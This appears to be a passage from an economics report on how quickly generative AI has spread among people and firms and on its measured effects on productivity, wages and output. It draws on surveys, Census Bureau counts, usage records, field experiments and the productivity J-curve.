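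Recent data also leave out slow adopters. The WIPO figures end in 2023, so no country can have a lag of more than 14 years for 4G, which dates from 2009. Countries that adopt it later are missing from the average. This omission cannot explain the whole decline in lags. Comin and Hobijn's data run to 2003 and could show lags of up to 30 years for personal computers, yet nine-tenths of the countries in Comin and Mestieri's sample had lags of 17 years or less.

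The bias is harder to dismiss in estimates of how fast technologies spread after they arrive. Greene and colleagues report that the climb from 10 to 90 percent shortened from 44 years for the oldest technology in their data, first sold in 1743, to 7.2 years for the newest, first sold in 2011. But a technology from 2011 can have completed an S-curve by now only if it spread quickly. Slower ones may still succeed, but there are not yet decades of figures on them. Greene and colleagues also acknowledge that public statistics overrepresent technologies that succeeded. The evidence on recent decades is thin as well, because three quarters of the series with a known date cover technologies first sold by 1936.

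Many of the fastest recent technologies also run on networks built for earlier ones. Operators could put 4G equipment on existing masts and sell it to existing customers, and early internet users connected over telephone lines. In the WIPO estimates, lags fell by 0.9 percent with each later year of invention before 1990 and by 5.7 percent with each later year after 1990, but the second figure is based on only three generations of the same kind of network. Solar power and electric cars, which needed new factories and changes to the grid or the roadside, took decades to spread from their starting dates.

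The clearest acceleration is in how soon technologies are first used. Generative AI fits this pattern, since Fink and colleagues report that ChatGPT alone had about 500 million users a month by mid-2023. Intensive use may not follow as quickly, because Comin and Mestieri found that the technologies that reached poor countries soonest also had, on average, the widest gaps in use.

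## Surveys and records of who uses AI, and how much

By May 2026, 62 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI, software that creates text, images, audio or video on request. This suggests that AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. Americans used it during about 6 percent of their working hours, which suggests that most work still goes on without it.

### Individuals

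Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, made the most careful comparison with earlier technologies. They used a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. They copied their main question from a government survey that first asked about computers in 1984, so "Do you use a computer for your job?" became "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

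They measured adoption of each technology from the release of its first mass-market product. For personal computers this was the IBM PC, released in August 1981, and for generative AI it was ChatGPT, released in November 2022. For the internet they used April 1995, when the US government opened it to commercial traffic.

| Share of people using it | Generative AI after 2 years | Personal computer after 3 years | Internet after 2 years |
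|---|---|---|---|
| For any purpose | 39% | 20% | 20% |
| At work | 27% | 25% | No separate data |
| Outside work | 34% | 5% | No separate data |

AI's lead over the computer in adoption was almost entirely in use outside work. Households had to buy an expensive machine to use a computer in 1984, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. Bick and colleagues therefore warn that similar adoption at work does not mean the two technologies were equally useful.

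The comparison also depends on the starting dates. Three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make computer adoption look slower. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* also raises its estimate of the share of adults using AI in late 2024 from 39 percent to 45, and shows AI ahead of the computer at work as well.

AI use has kept growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a regularly updated monitor, puts it at 62 percent for May 2026. The internet took about seven years to reach 60 percent. The evidence on use at work is less consistent. Bick and colleagues and the pollster Gallup both find the share of workers using AI rising towards 50 percent, but a third survey in the Stanford monitor shows a recent fall.

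### How much of their work people do with it

Nearly 90 percent of people who use generative AI do so every week, according to the Stanford monitor, but only about a quarter do so every day. Daily users are therefore about 15 percent of adults.

The survey by Bick and colleagues also covers working time. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, reports that the share of workers who had used AI for their job in the previous week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, they use AI for roughly six and a half hours of a 40-hour week.

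*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a quarterly series by Bick and colleagues, estimates that AI saved 1.4 percent of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. That is a little over two hours a week for each user. These figures are rough because they rely on users' guesses at how much longer the same work would have taken without AI.

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which they regularly used AI for. More than 20 percent of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent used it in only one out of six. AI use did not reach 70 percent for any single task. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

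In a summary for Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre, Bick and colleagues report that about 87 percent of computer and information research scientists used AI, compared with 5 percent of animal caretakers. A common method of predicting AI use from the content of a job implied that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use it, but only 17 percent did. To explain the gap, Bick and colleagues point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors.

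People who do nearly the same work often differ in whether they use AI at all, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Experience seems to matter more. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, though perhaps only because enthusiasts start earlier and use it more. Workers whose jobs suited AI were also more likely to use it at home, which enthusiasm explains less well. This suggests that once people have made the effort to learn AI, they find further uses for it. If so, today's beginners will use AI more as they gain experience, even if the models don't improve.

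### The Census Bureau's count of businesses

The U.S. Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023. It contacts 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a sample of 1.2 million, so each answers about once every twelve weeks. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) averaged the last six surveys up to 4 October 2026.

| Employees | Share of businesses using AI |
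|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Businesses with fewer than five employees are slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to nineteen. Among businesses of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Large firms are also more likely to use AI in Britain, where the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 49 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 28 percent of those with fewer than ten.

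The American figures do not form one continuous series, because the Census Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use "in any of its business functions". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that in interviews before the change, some people answered no to the old question and then mentioned using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

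The Census Bureau's broader question raised the measured share of businesses using AI from about 10 to about 18 percent within weeks. In manufacturing, the share rose by 159 percent. Joining the data from before and after the change would show a surge in AI use in late 2025 that did not happen. The change also left researchers without a consistent record of growth since 2023, and Ramp's economist spoke to a colleague at the Census Bureau who had opposed it for that reason.

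The second change followed a presidential order to call the technology "Super Intelligence". Since 19 October 2026 the Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also replaced examples such as machine learning and voice recognition with uses such as "SI-powered forecasting or pricing". The share of businesses answering that they do not know has since risen, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). About a tenth already gave that answer in late 2025. A rise or fall in reported use after October 2026 could therefore come from the new name, the new examples or a real change in use, so the figures up to early October are the last that researchers can safely compare with one another.

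Short-term changes can be misleading even when the survey question stays the same. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies, from about 14 to 12 percent. Under the broader question, the share of large companies using AI rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to nearly 41 percent in October.

### Why other counts are so much higher

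Ramp, which provides company payment cards, counts a business as an adopter if it pays an AI company. By that measure, more than half of businesses had adopted AI by September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The count covers Ramp's customers, many of them in technology and finance, so it probably overstates adoption in the whole economy. It also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, which has the opposite effect.

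Surveys of senior executives give higher figures still. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69 percent said their firm used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports 78 percent for the American part of that survey. The Census Bureau's figure for the same winter was 18 percent.

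Allen attributes most of the difference to how the surveys weight large and small firms. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more employ over half of all workers. Each firm counts equally in the Census figure, but in proportion to its workforce in the 78 percent figure.

Estimates of AI use depend on whether they count firms that use AI, workers at those firms, or workers who use it themselves. Suppose a town has nine firms with ten workers each and one with 210, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 10 percent of firms use AI, but 70 percent of workers are at a firm that uses it. If a third of the large firm's staff use it themselves, 23 percent of all workers use AI.

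But weighting explains less of the gap than Allen suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that weighting by employment raises the 18 percent figure to 32 percent. That accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys. Most of the rest must come from who answered and what they counted as use. Allen notes that people who answer the Census survey may think only substantial use counts, and that executives may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI.

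The survey of workers suggests that the Census count is too low. The working paper estimates that firms whose staff used AI for work tasks employed 41 percent of workers. Around the same time, 41 percent of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used AI for their job. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used it, which is implausible. The two surveys cover somewhat different workers, and some workers may overstate their use, but many people who answer for a business probably do not know whether their colleagues use AI.

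| Source | What it counts | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses that used AI in the last two weeks | 24.6%, October 2026 |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers at such businesses | 32%, winter 2025–26 |
| Bick and colleagues | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45%, May 2026 |
| Ramp | Its business customers that pay for AI | Over 50%, September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries whose executives report AI use | 69%, winter 2025–26 |

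The Census survey is the best guide to what a typical small business does. The executives' answers are closer to an upper limit on how many workers have access to AI through their employer.

### What firms do with it

Executives who reported high adoption of AI also reported little effect. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

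The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cutting employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 percent, which is still only about three quarters of a percentage point a year. A separate sample of American employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Executives know their own firms' plans, but most had not seen a measurable effect on which to base a forecast.

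A later round of the survey, between May and July 2026, covered seven countries. The Stanford monitor reports that on balance only 4 percent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years. If the firms' forecasts are right, most further growth in AI use will come from firms that already use it.

Those firms could use AI much more than they do. In the Census working paper, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Using the same data, Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 64 percent had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI. About 15 percent had trained existing staff, about 15 percent had built new workflows, and about 1 percent had hired someone with AI skills. Most adopters were thus roughly where the Taftville mill was when it installed an electric motor but kept its shafts and belts.

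Large companies' annual reports show a similar pattern. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score about 500 of the largest American companies from 1 to 5, based on what their reports said about AI. In 2025, 11 percent had AI deeply embedded in their business, and another 10 percent used it in production with definite financial goals. The combined share was 5 percent in 2022.

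This is a stricter test than a survey answer because the law forbids companies to mislead investors. But it measures how important AI is to a company's strategy as well as how much the company uses it. Technology companies make up about two thirds of the deep adopters, and some of them, such as Meta, build AI into the products they sell. A retailer that used AI in every office without publicizing it could score lower.

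### Records of ChatGPT and Claude use

AI companies can measure how much customers use their products without relying on anyone's memory. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

Use was measured in output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. Total output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and output among organisations that had signed up by June 2025 grew nearly fourfold. Total output therefore rose by six times its June 2025 level, and existing customers contributed almost three of those six, or about half of the growth. Tokens are an imperfect measure of depth of use, because longer answers raise the count even if people ask no more questions.

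Use was spread across many kinds of jobs. Six months after the average organisation signed up, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11 percent of its weekly users and executives about 9 percent, with smaller shares in finance, marketing and sales. Managers and directors accounted for about 24 percent. Trainees and others early in their careers used it most, sending eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. More than half of users wrote documents with it.

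These records leave out employees who never log in, so they cannot show what share of accountants or engineers use AI. The organisations in the records are also unusual. Among listed American companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-adopter. Adopters had also spent more per employee on research and on administration and sales, a rough measure of intangible capital. Chatterji and colleagues take this as a sign that AI, like earlier general-purpose technologies, depends on investments a firm has already made. Among adopters, however, larger companies used AI less per employee.

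*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to compare use between countries. It divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country that used Claude in proportion to its working-age population would score 1.

| Place | Claude use relative to working-age population |
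|---|---|
| Israel | 7 |
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

Singapore used Claude about 23 times as heavily as Nigeria. Within the United States, Washington, DC, and Utah had the highest scores on the same measure, both about 3.8. The gap between countries resembles the one Comin and Mestieri found in the use of earlier technologies. But a country can score low because its people prefer another company's product. Over a third of the conversations also concerned computing and mathematics, so Claude's users in 2025 were not typical of AI users in general.

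Appel and colleagues also examined use of Claude through its API, which lets a company's own software send requests to the model. In 77 percent of this business use, the software handed Claude a task with little discussion, compared with about half of conversations on Claude's website. Surveys of workers can miss this use because it can happen without an employee taking part in each exchange. Appel and colleagues suspect that complex uses require firms to gather scattered information and modernise their data, which could be slow and expensive.

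It is hard to tell from such records what people use AI to do. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with published data from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot and found little agreement on which tasks were common. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, although only 2.4 percent of workers have an occupation that officially includes that task. Without information about users' jobs, software can put a lawyer editing a contract and a scientist editing a paper in the same category.

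### Whether AI is the fastest-spreading technology in history

*2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (Wagener, 2025), a report for the technology industry association CCIA, calls generative AI "the most rapidly adopted general purpose technology in history". Appel and colleagues refer to its "unprecedented adoption speed". The organisations behind both statements have an interest in the claim, but independent evidence supports part of it.

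*After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares ChatGPT with household technologies from electricity to the microwave oven. If the historical trend had continued, a technology released in 2022 would have needed about eight years to reach 10 percent of Americans and ten and a half to reach 30 percent. Ten percent of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its release, and 30 percent were about six months later. Epoch AI concludes that AI has spread faster than "almost all" technologies. The comparison favours ChatGPT because it sets people using a free service against households buying an appliance, but that alone cannot explain so large a gap. Counting from the release of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, would add only two years to ChatGPT's times.

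The claim therefore holds for first use by individuals, at least among major technologies, but it is less certain for work. The share of workers using AI rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, another series by Bick and colleagues. If adoption followed a logistic curve that eventually reached everyone, growth at that pace would take about 15 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, or about 11 years if measured from the November 2024 reading of 31 percent. AI spread much faster than this in its first two years, but its recent pace among workers is not far from the median of 17 years for the digital technologies that Greene and colleagues studied.

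Nobody can yet say whether AI is setting a record for depth of use. The computer questions that Bick and colleagues copied asked only whether people used a computer, so there is no comparable 1984 figure for the share of work hours spent using one. The available measures of AI's depth of use are rising from a low level, and their future path is very uncertain. The share of work hours with AI assistance will reach a quarter in five or six years if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate as since 2024, or in thirteen to fifteen years if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year.

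## Experiments and firm records on what AI changes at work

AI often makes a single task much faster, but the gain tends to be smaller over a worker's whole week, and smaller again in a firm's output. The experiments reviewed in *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) fit this pattern. In controlled trials, where researchers set people a task and let some of them use AI, productivity rose by 20 to 60 percent. In field experiments, where people did their normal jobs, it rose by 15 to 30 percent. Gains were generally smaller still in natural experiments, where researchers studied a rollout they had not designed. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the figures are a poor guide to work that has unclear goals or depends on colleagues.

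### Customer support

The best-known field study is *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. A company that provided technical support to businesses gave its agents an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Using data on about 5,000 agents, they found that the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15 percent. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, apparently because the assistant passed on the best agents' methods. The assistant ran on an early version of the technology behind ChatGPT, so the exact figure is now mainly of historical interest.

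*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Taobao received about 400,000 requests a day for help with refunds, returns and other issues after a purchase. Alibaba chose at random which customer-service agents got an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution. Agents could send the draft, change it or ignore it. Those with access finished chats faster and got better ratings, but their customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days.

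The weakest agents improved most, while the top-rated fifth saw their ratings fall and more of their customers come back for help. Agents on Taobao handle several chats at once, and the top agents took longer to return to each customer when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues suspect the assistant interrupted a routine that already worked well.

Random assignment makes it fairly certain that AI caused these changes. But agents with and without the assistant had the same managers, rules and division of work, and the slow part of adoption is largely changing those. A similar experiment with electric motors in 1895, in mills that kept their shafts and belts, would have missed most of the gains that motors later produced. Such experiments can also overstate a technology's benefits, because speeding up one step does not always speed up the whole process.

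### From a faster task to more output

Suppose an insurance assessor spends a fifth of a 40-hour week on drafting and research, and AI cuts the time those tasks take by 30 percent. AI then frees 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 percent of the assessor's hours, or 2.4 hours a week.

The assessor works in an office with nine others. Each claim takes four hours to prepare, so the ten of them prepare 100 a week. One manager then approves the claims at 24 minutes each, which fills a 40-hour week. With AI, a claim takes only 3.76 hours to prepare, so the assessors could finish 106 a week. But the manager can still approve only 100, so the office settles no more claims than before, even though every assessor truthfully reports saving time.

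Now suppose the office lets assessors approve the simplest claims. Each claim takes 4.16 hours to prepare and approve, and the eleven people have 440 hours a week between them, so they can settle almost 106 claims a week. The ten assessors together need to spend only a little over two hours a week on approvals. But first somebody has to notice the bottleneck, rewrite the approval rules and train the assessors, which may take much longer than installing the software.

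| | Claims settled per week |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 |
| With AI and the old approval rules | 100 |
| With AI and shared approvals | Almost 106 |

An experiment that gave AI to half of the assessors and timed their work would show the same 6 percent saving under either set of rules. The example also assumes that more claims are waiting. If none are, the office gains only by cutting staff hours or giving people other useful work.

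### Wages and hours in Denmark

If AI made workers much more productive, their pay or hours might change. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for such changes in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations well suited to AI chatbots, including software development, marketing, law and teaching. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

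Humlum and Vestergaard compared how the pay of chatbot users and non-users had changed since November 2022. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent. This held even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Users did earn more than similar non-users, by about 9 percent if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4 percent if it did not, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

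One reason is that the average time saving was small. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put it at 3 percent, far below the gains in most experiments. The other reason is that people moved some of the saved time to other tasks. In the 2026 version, 85 percent of users said they had done this, while fewer than 10 percent took more breaks.

Some of those other tasks existed only because of AI. Checking AI's output and making sure its use followed the rules accounted for 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks, and fitting AI into the workplace made up another 26 percent. A tenth of the teachers who had never used a chatbot also had extra work, mostly because their students were using chatbots.

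Employers strongly influenced how much people used AI. Where they did nothing to promote it, 41 percent of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7 percent used one daily. Where they encouraged its use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 93 percent had tried one and 28 percent used one daily. Even so, total employment and early-career jobs changed no differently at workplaces that did all three.

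The official records showed a change only in people's occupations. Chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' earnings. Too few users moved to raise the average pay of users overall. It is unclear which came first. A chatbot may help people change occupation, or people who have just changed may find a chatbot especially useful.

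Productivity could have changed even though AI had no effect on pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard had no financial data on firms after 2022, so they could not measure output or profit. If a law firm used AI to write better contracts, charge its clients less or earn more for its partners, its employees' wages and hours might not change.

The comparison would also miss any effect that users and non-users shared. For example, early-career employment fell in several of the eleven occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, so chatbot use probably didn't cause much of the fall. Employers of both kinds could still have hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to replace them. Humlum and Vestergaard think shared effects were small, partly because 99.5 percent of non-users said AI had not affected their pay and the eleven occupations kept a steady 20 percent share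 of all hours worked in Denmark.

For these occupations, then, the lag between ChatGPT's release and a measurable effect on pay or hours was at least two years. The Danish data don't show how much longer it might be, and they end too early to show the effects of more capable AI systems released since.

### Teaching firms how to reorganise

In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning worked with 515 fast-growing startups and gave some of them information about how other firms had changed their production to use AI. The experiment varied who knew how to reorganise a firm around AI, whereas most experiments vary who has it.

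The informed startups found 44 percent more uses for AI than the others, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment, and their demand for labour did not change.

The revenue figure is a poor guide to how much a typical startup would gain, because the gains were largest in the top tenth of firms and a few big successes can raise an average a lot. Startups also have few old routines to dismantle, so the result may not apply to established firms. But the experiment is good evidence that not knowing where to use AI holds firms back, and that information can help them find uses sooner.

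Firms can also hire people who have that knowledge. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tracked AI specialists as they moved among more than 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired specialists from firms that had few layers of management and experimented constantly. Hiring from other firms brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues argue that people in the first kind of firm learn how to fit AI to a particular business, which manuals rarely teach. If they are right, a shortage of people with this experience could slow adoption even where the software is cheap.

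### Losses in American factories

Older firms have more to reorganise, and the best evidence on how much this hurts them comes from manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied uses such as cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will break down. Their data, all from before ChatGPT, come from a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants in 2021 and records of about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. By 2021 about 23 percent of American plants used some form of AI.

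Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. McElheran and colleagues measured AI use with an index. Among otherwise similar plants in 2021, a score one standard deviation higher went with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity (TFP). When they followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, the loss was about 2 percent.

A third method estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowers TFP by 44 percent. It compares plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with otherwise similar plants whose managers did not. The second group used 0.08 of a standard deviation more AI and produced about 6 percent less per worker. The method attributes this whole difference to AI and multiplies it by about twelve to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation. An adjustment for capital then gives the 44 percent loss. If the plants also differed in some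 other way that affected productivity, the method would multiply that effect by twelve as well.

McElheran and colleagues checked for this by looking at plants where expertise made no difference to AI use, such as workshops that make small custom orders. Expertise made no clear difference to productivity there either, which supports their method. But the estimate applies only to the 3 percent or so of plants that adopted AI because they had the expertise. Those plants were much less likely than average to be highly digitised, so they had less of the data that AI needs. For most manufacturers, a loss of 1 or 2 percent is a better estimate.

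Plants that adopted AI also accumulated more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and, in the short run, employed fewer people. McElheran and colleagues therefore think the loss was real, not just a result of how statisticians count investment. For instance, an AI system that adjusts a production line may have to try many poor settings before it finds a better one, and a cautious manager may keep the old line running as a backup.

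The effect of AI depended strongly on a firm's age. The table applies the estimates to firms of four ages, again for a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use.

| Age of firm | Effect on productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in revenue per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | 0% | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4% | 0% |

The average firm in the data, which was 25 years old, lost about 2 percent in productivity by 2017 and then gained only 0.3 percent over the next four years, relative to firms that used less AI. The two figures measure productivity differently, but they suggest that a typical adopter had recovered less than a fifth of its loss by 2021. Early adopters did better at expanding, with employment growing by an extra 0.8 percent and revenue by an extra 0.5 percent over those four years.

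Even this modest recovery may be overstated, because the estimate leaves out firms that closed before 2021. McElheran and colleagues also cannot tell how long the dip lasts, because they do not know which year each firm adopted AI.

Older plants seem to have suffered more because AI displaced management practices that had served them well. At plants more than 25 years old, AI use led ordinary workers to review performance figures less often, and fewer workers knew the production targets. A factory can keep much of its knowledge in such routines. At one car plant, workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that managers could pass the solutions on to everyone doing the same job.

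McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' loss to the decline of these practices. A share of about a third fits their numbers better, because successive percentage losses compound rather than add. Both figures come from the comparison based on AI expertise, so their size is uncertain.

Firms that were trying to enter new markets or launch new products lost less than others, perhaps because higher sales let them spread the cost of AI over more output. Plants that did not use AI were more productive if other plants in the same company did, which suggests that one plant's experience can help the rest.

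Chatbots need no robots or new production lines, so adopting them may disrupt an office less than industrial AI disrupts a factory. The evidence from large companies is mixed. Yu and colleagues scored the largest American companies on their use of AI. They found that profit margins followed a J-curve from no adoption to deep adoption, but revenue per employee was not significantly linked to AI use. They do not claim that AI caused the profit pattern, which could also arise if companies that were already more profitable went further with AI.

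## What productivity statistics show, and what they miss

American output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic than in the 2010s, but most evidence suggests AI has contributed little to the speedup. National statistics would miss part of AI's effect even if it were large, because they record what firms spend on reorganising but leave out most of the value of what the spending creates.

### The productivity J-curve

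*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) describes a company that wants its customers to order online. Its staff write software, redesign how the company handles orders and teach customers to use the new system. This work produces nothing the company can sell, and its accounts treat most of the staff's wages as an ordinary running cost, even though the staff are building an asset that will help the company for years. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Chad Syverson points out that if such employees had put up an office building instead, standard accounting would have counted it as investment, and so as output.

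The company therefore looks less productive than it is. Later, the new system helps the company produce more. Statisticians count the extra output but not the asset behind it, so they attribute the gain to higher total factor productivity (TFP), and the company looks more productive than it is. On a graph, the error in measured productivity dips below zero and then climbs above it, roughly like a letter J.

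An example with invented numbers shows both errors. A firm's only input is its 100 workers, who each make $100,000 of goods a year. In year 1, ten of them stop making goods to redesign the work and train their colleagues. This creates an asset worth $1 million, equal to the output the firm gave up. In year 2, all 100 workers make goods again, and the asset adds $1.1 million to output before it wears out.

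| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $11.1 million |
| Uncounted asset produced | None | $1.0 million | None |
| Uncounted asset's contribution as an input | None | None | $1.1 million |
| Measured TFP | 100 | 90 | 111 |
| True TFP | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Measured TFP falls by 10 percent and then rises by 23 percent, while true TFP never changes. The workers do produce 11 percent more in year 2 than at the start, but because of an earlier investment, not greater efficiency. If AI also made the firm more efficient, true TFP would rise too, and the same two errors would distort the measured rise.

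### The formula

An economy contains firms at every stage, so some of the errors cancel out. The remaining error depends mainly on whether uncounted investment is growing faster than the capital stock. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, use this version of the formula:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = θg_A − θ(g_I − g_K).

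Here θ is uncounted investment as a share of total output (including that investment), g_A is measured TFP growth, g_I is the growth of uncounted investment, and g_K is the growth of capital.

Suppose, again using invented numbers, that uncounted investment makes up 5 percent of output, capital grows by 3 percent a year and measured TFP grows by 1 percent. If uncounted investment grows by 25 percent a year, the error is 0.05 × 1 − 0.05 × (25 − 3), or about −1.05 percentage points, so true TFP grows by about 2 percent. If uncounted investment later stops growing, the error becomes 0.05 × 1 − 0.05 × (0 − 3), or +0.2 points, and true TFP grows by 0.8 percent.

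A large amount of uncounted investment does not by itself distort growth rates much. If it grew at the same rate as capital, the error in this example would be only 0.05 percentage points, no matter how many people were doing redesign work.

### Looking for hidden capital in share prices

Since nobody records this investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. If a company's recorded assets are worth $1 billion and investors value the company at $1.5 billion, the difference may be the value of its trained staff and better processes. Among listed American companies from 1961 to 2017, they found that each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about a dollar of market value, and each dollar of accumulated research and development (R&D) with roughly $1.90 to $3. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson and others estimated as much as $11.80 for each dollar of computers,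 with a wide margin of error.

R&D distorted measured productivity growth very little, because firms had been investing in it steadily for decades. Computers and software mattered much more. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that, after adjusting for the hidden capital that accompanies computers and software, American TFP was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. That gap built up over many years. Spread over four decades, it would average a little under 0.4 percentage points of growth a year.

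The 15.9 percent figure is for computers in general. For AI alone, the 2018 version gives only a rough calculation. American economic growth slowed from 2.72 percent a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17 percent in 2010–2017, a loss equal to about $107 billion in 2017. Companies were investing about $26 billion to $39 billion a year in AI. To account for the whole loss, each of those dollars would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment alongside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this possible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when firms spent far less on AI.

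The method depends on investors valuing companies correctly. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, note that when a share price exceeds a company's estimated worth, the estimate may be missing intangible assets or the shares may be in a bubble, and they see signs of bubbles in parts of the AI industry. Much of the recent rise in share prices has also come from companies that help build AI infrastructure, and their prices are weak evidence of whether the banks and hospitals that use AI have built anything of lasting value. The economist and former White House adviser Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calculates that seven such companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT's release.

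### Whether the J-curve can excuse any result

The J-curve can explain slow productivity growth as a sign that firms are still investing, and fast growth as a sign that the investment is paying off. In the Economic Innovation Group essay, Syverson accepts the point about slow growth, arguing that persistently slow measured growth, even with AI in wide use, would not show that AI was having no effect. He adds that for earlier technologies the period of understatement could last well over a decade. If AI follows the same schedule, disappointing figures in 2035 would still not settle whether it was having an effect.

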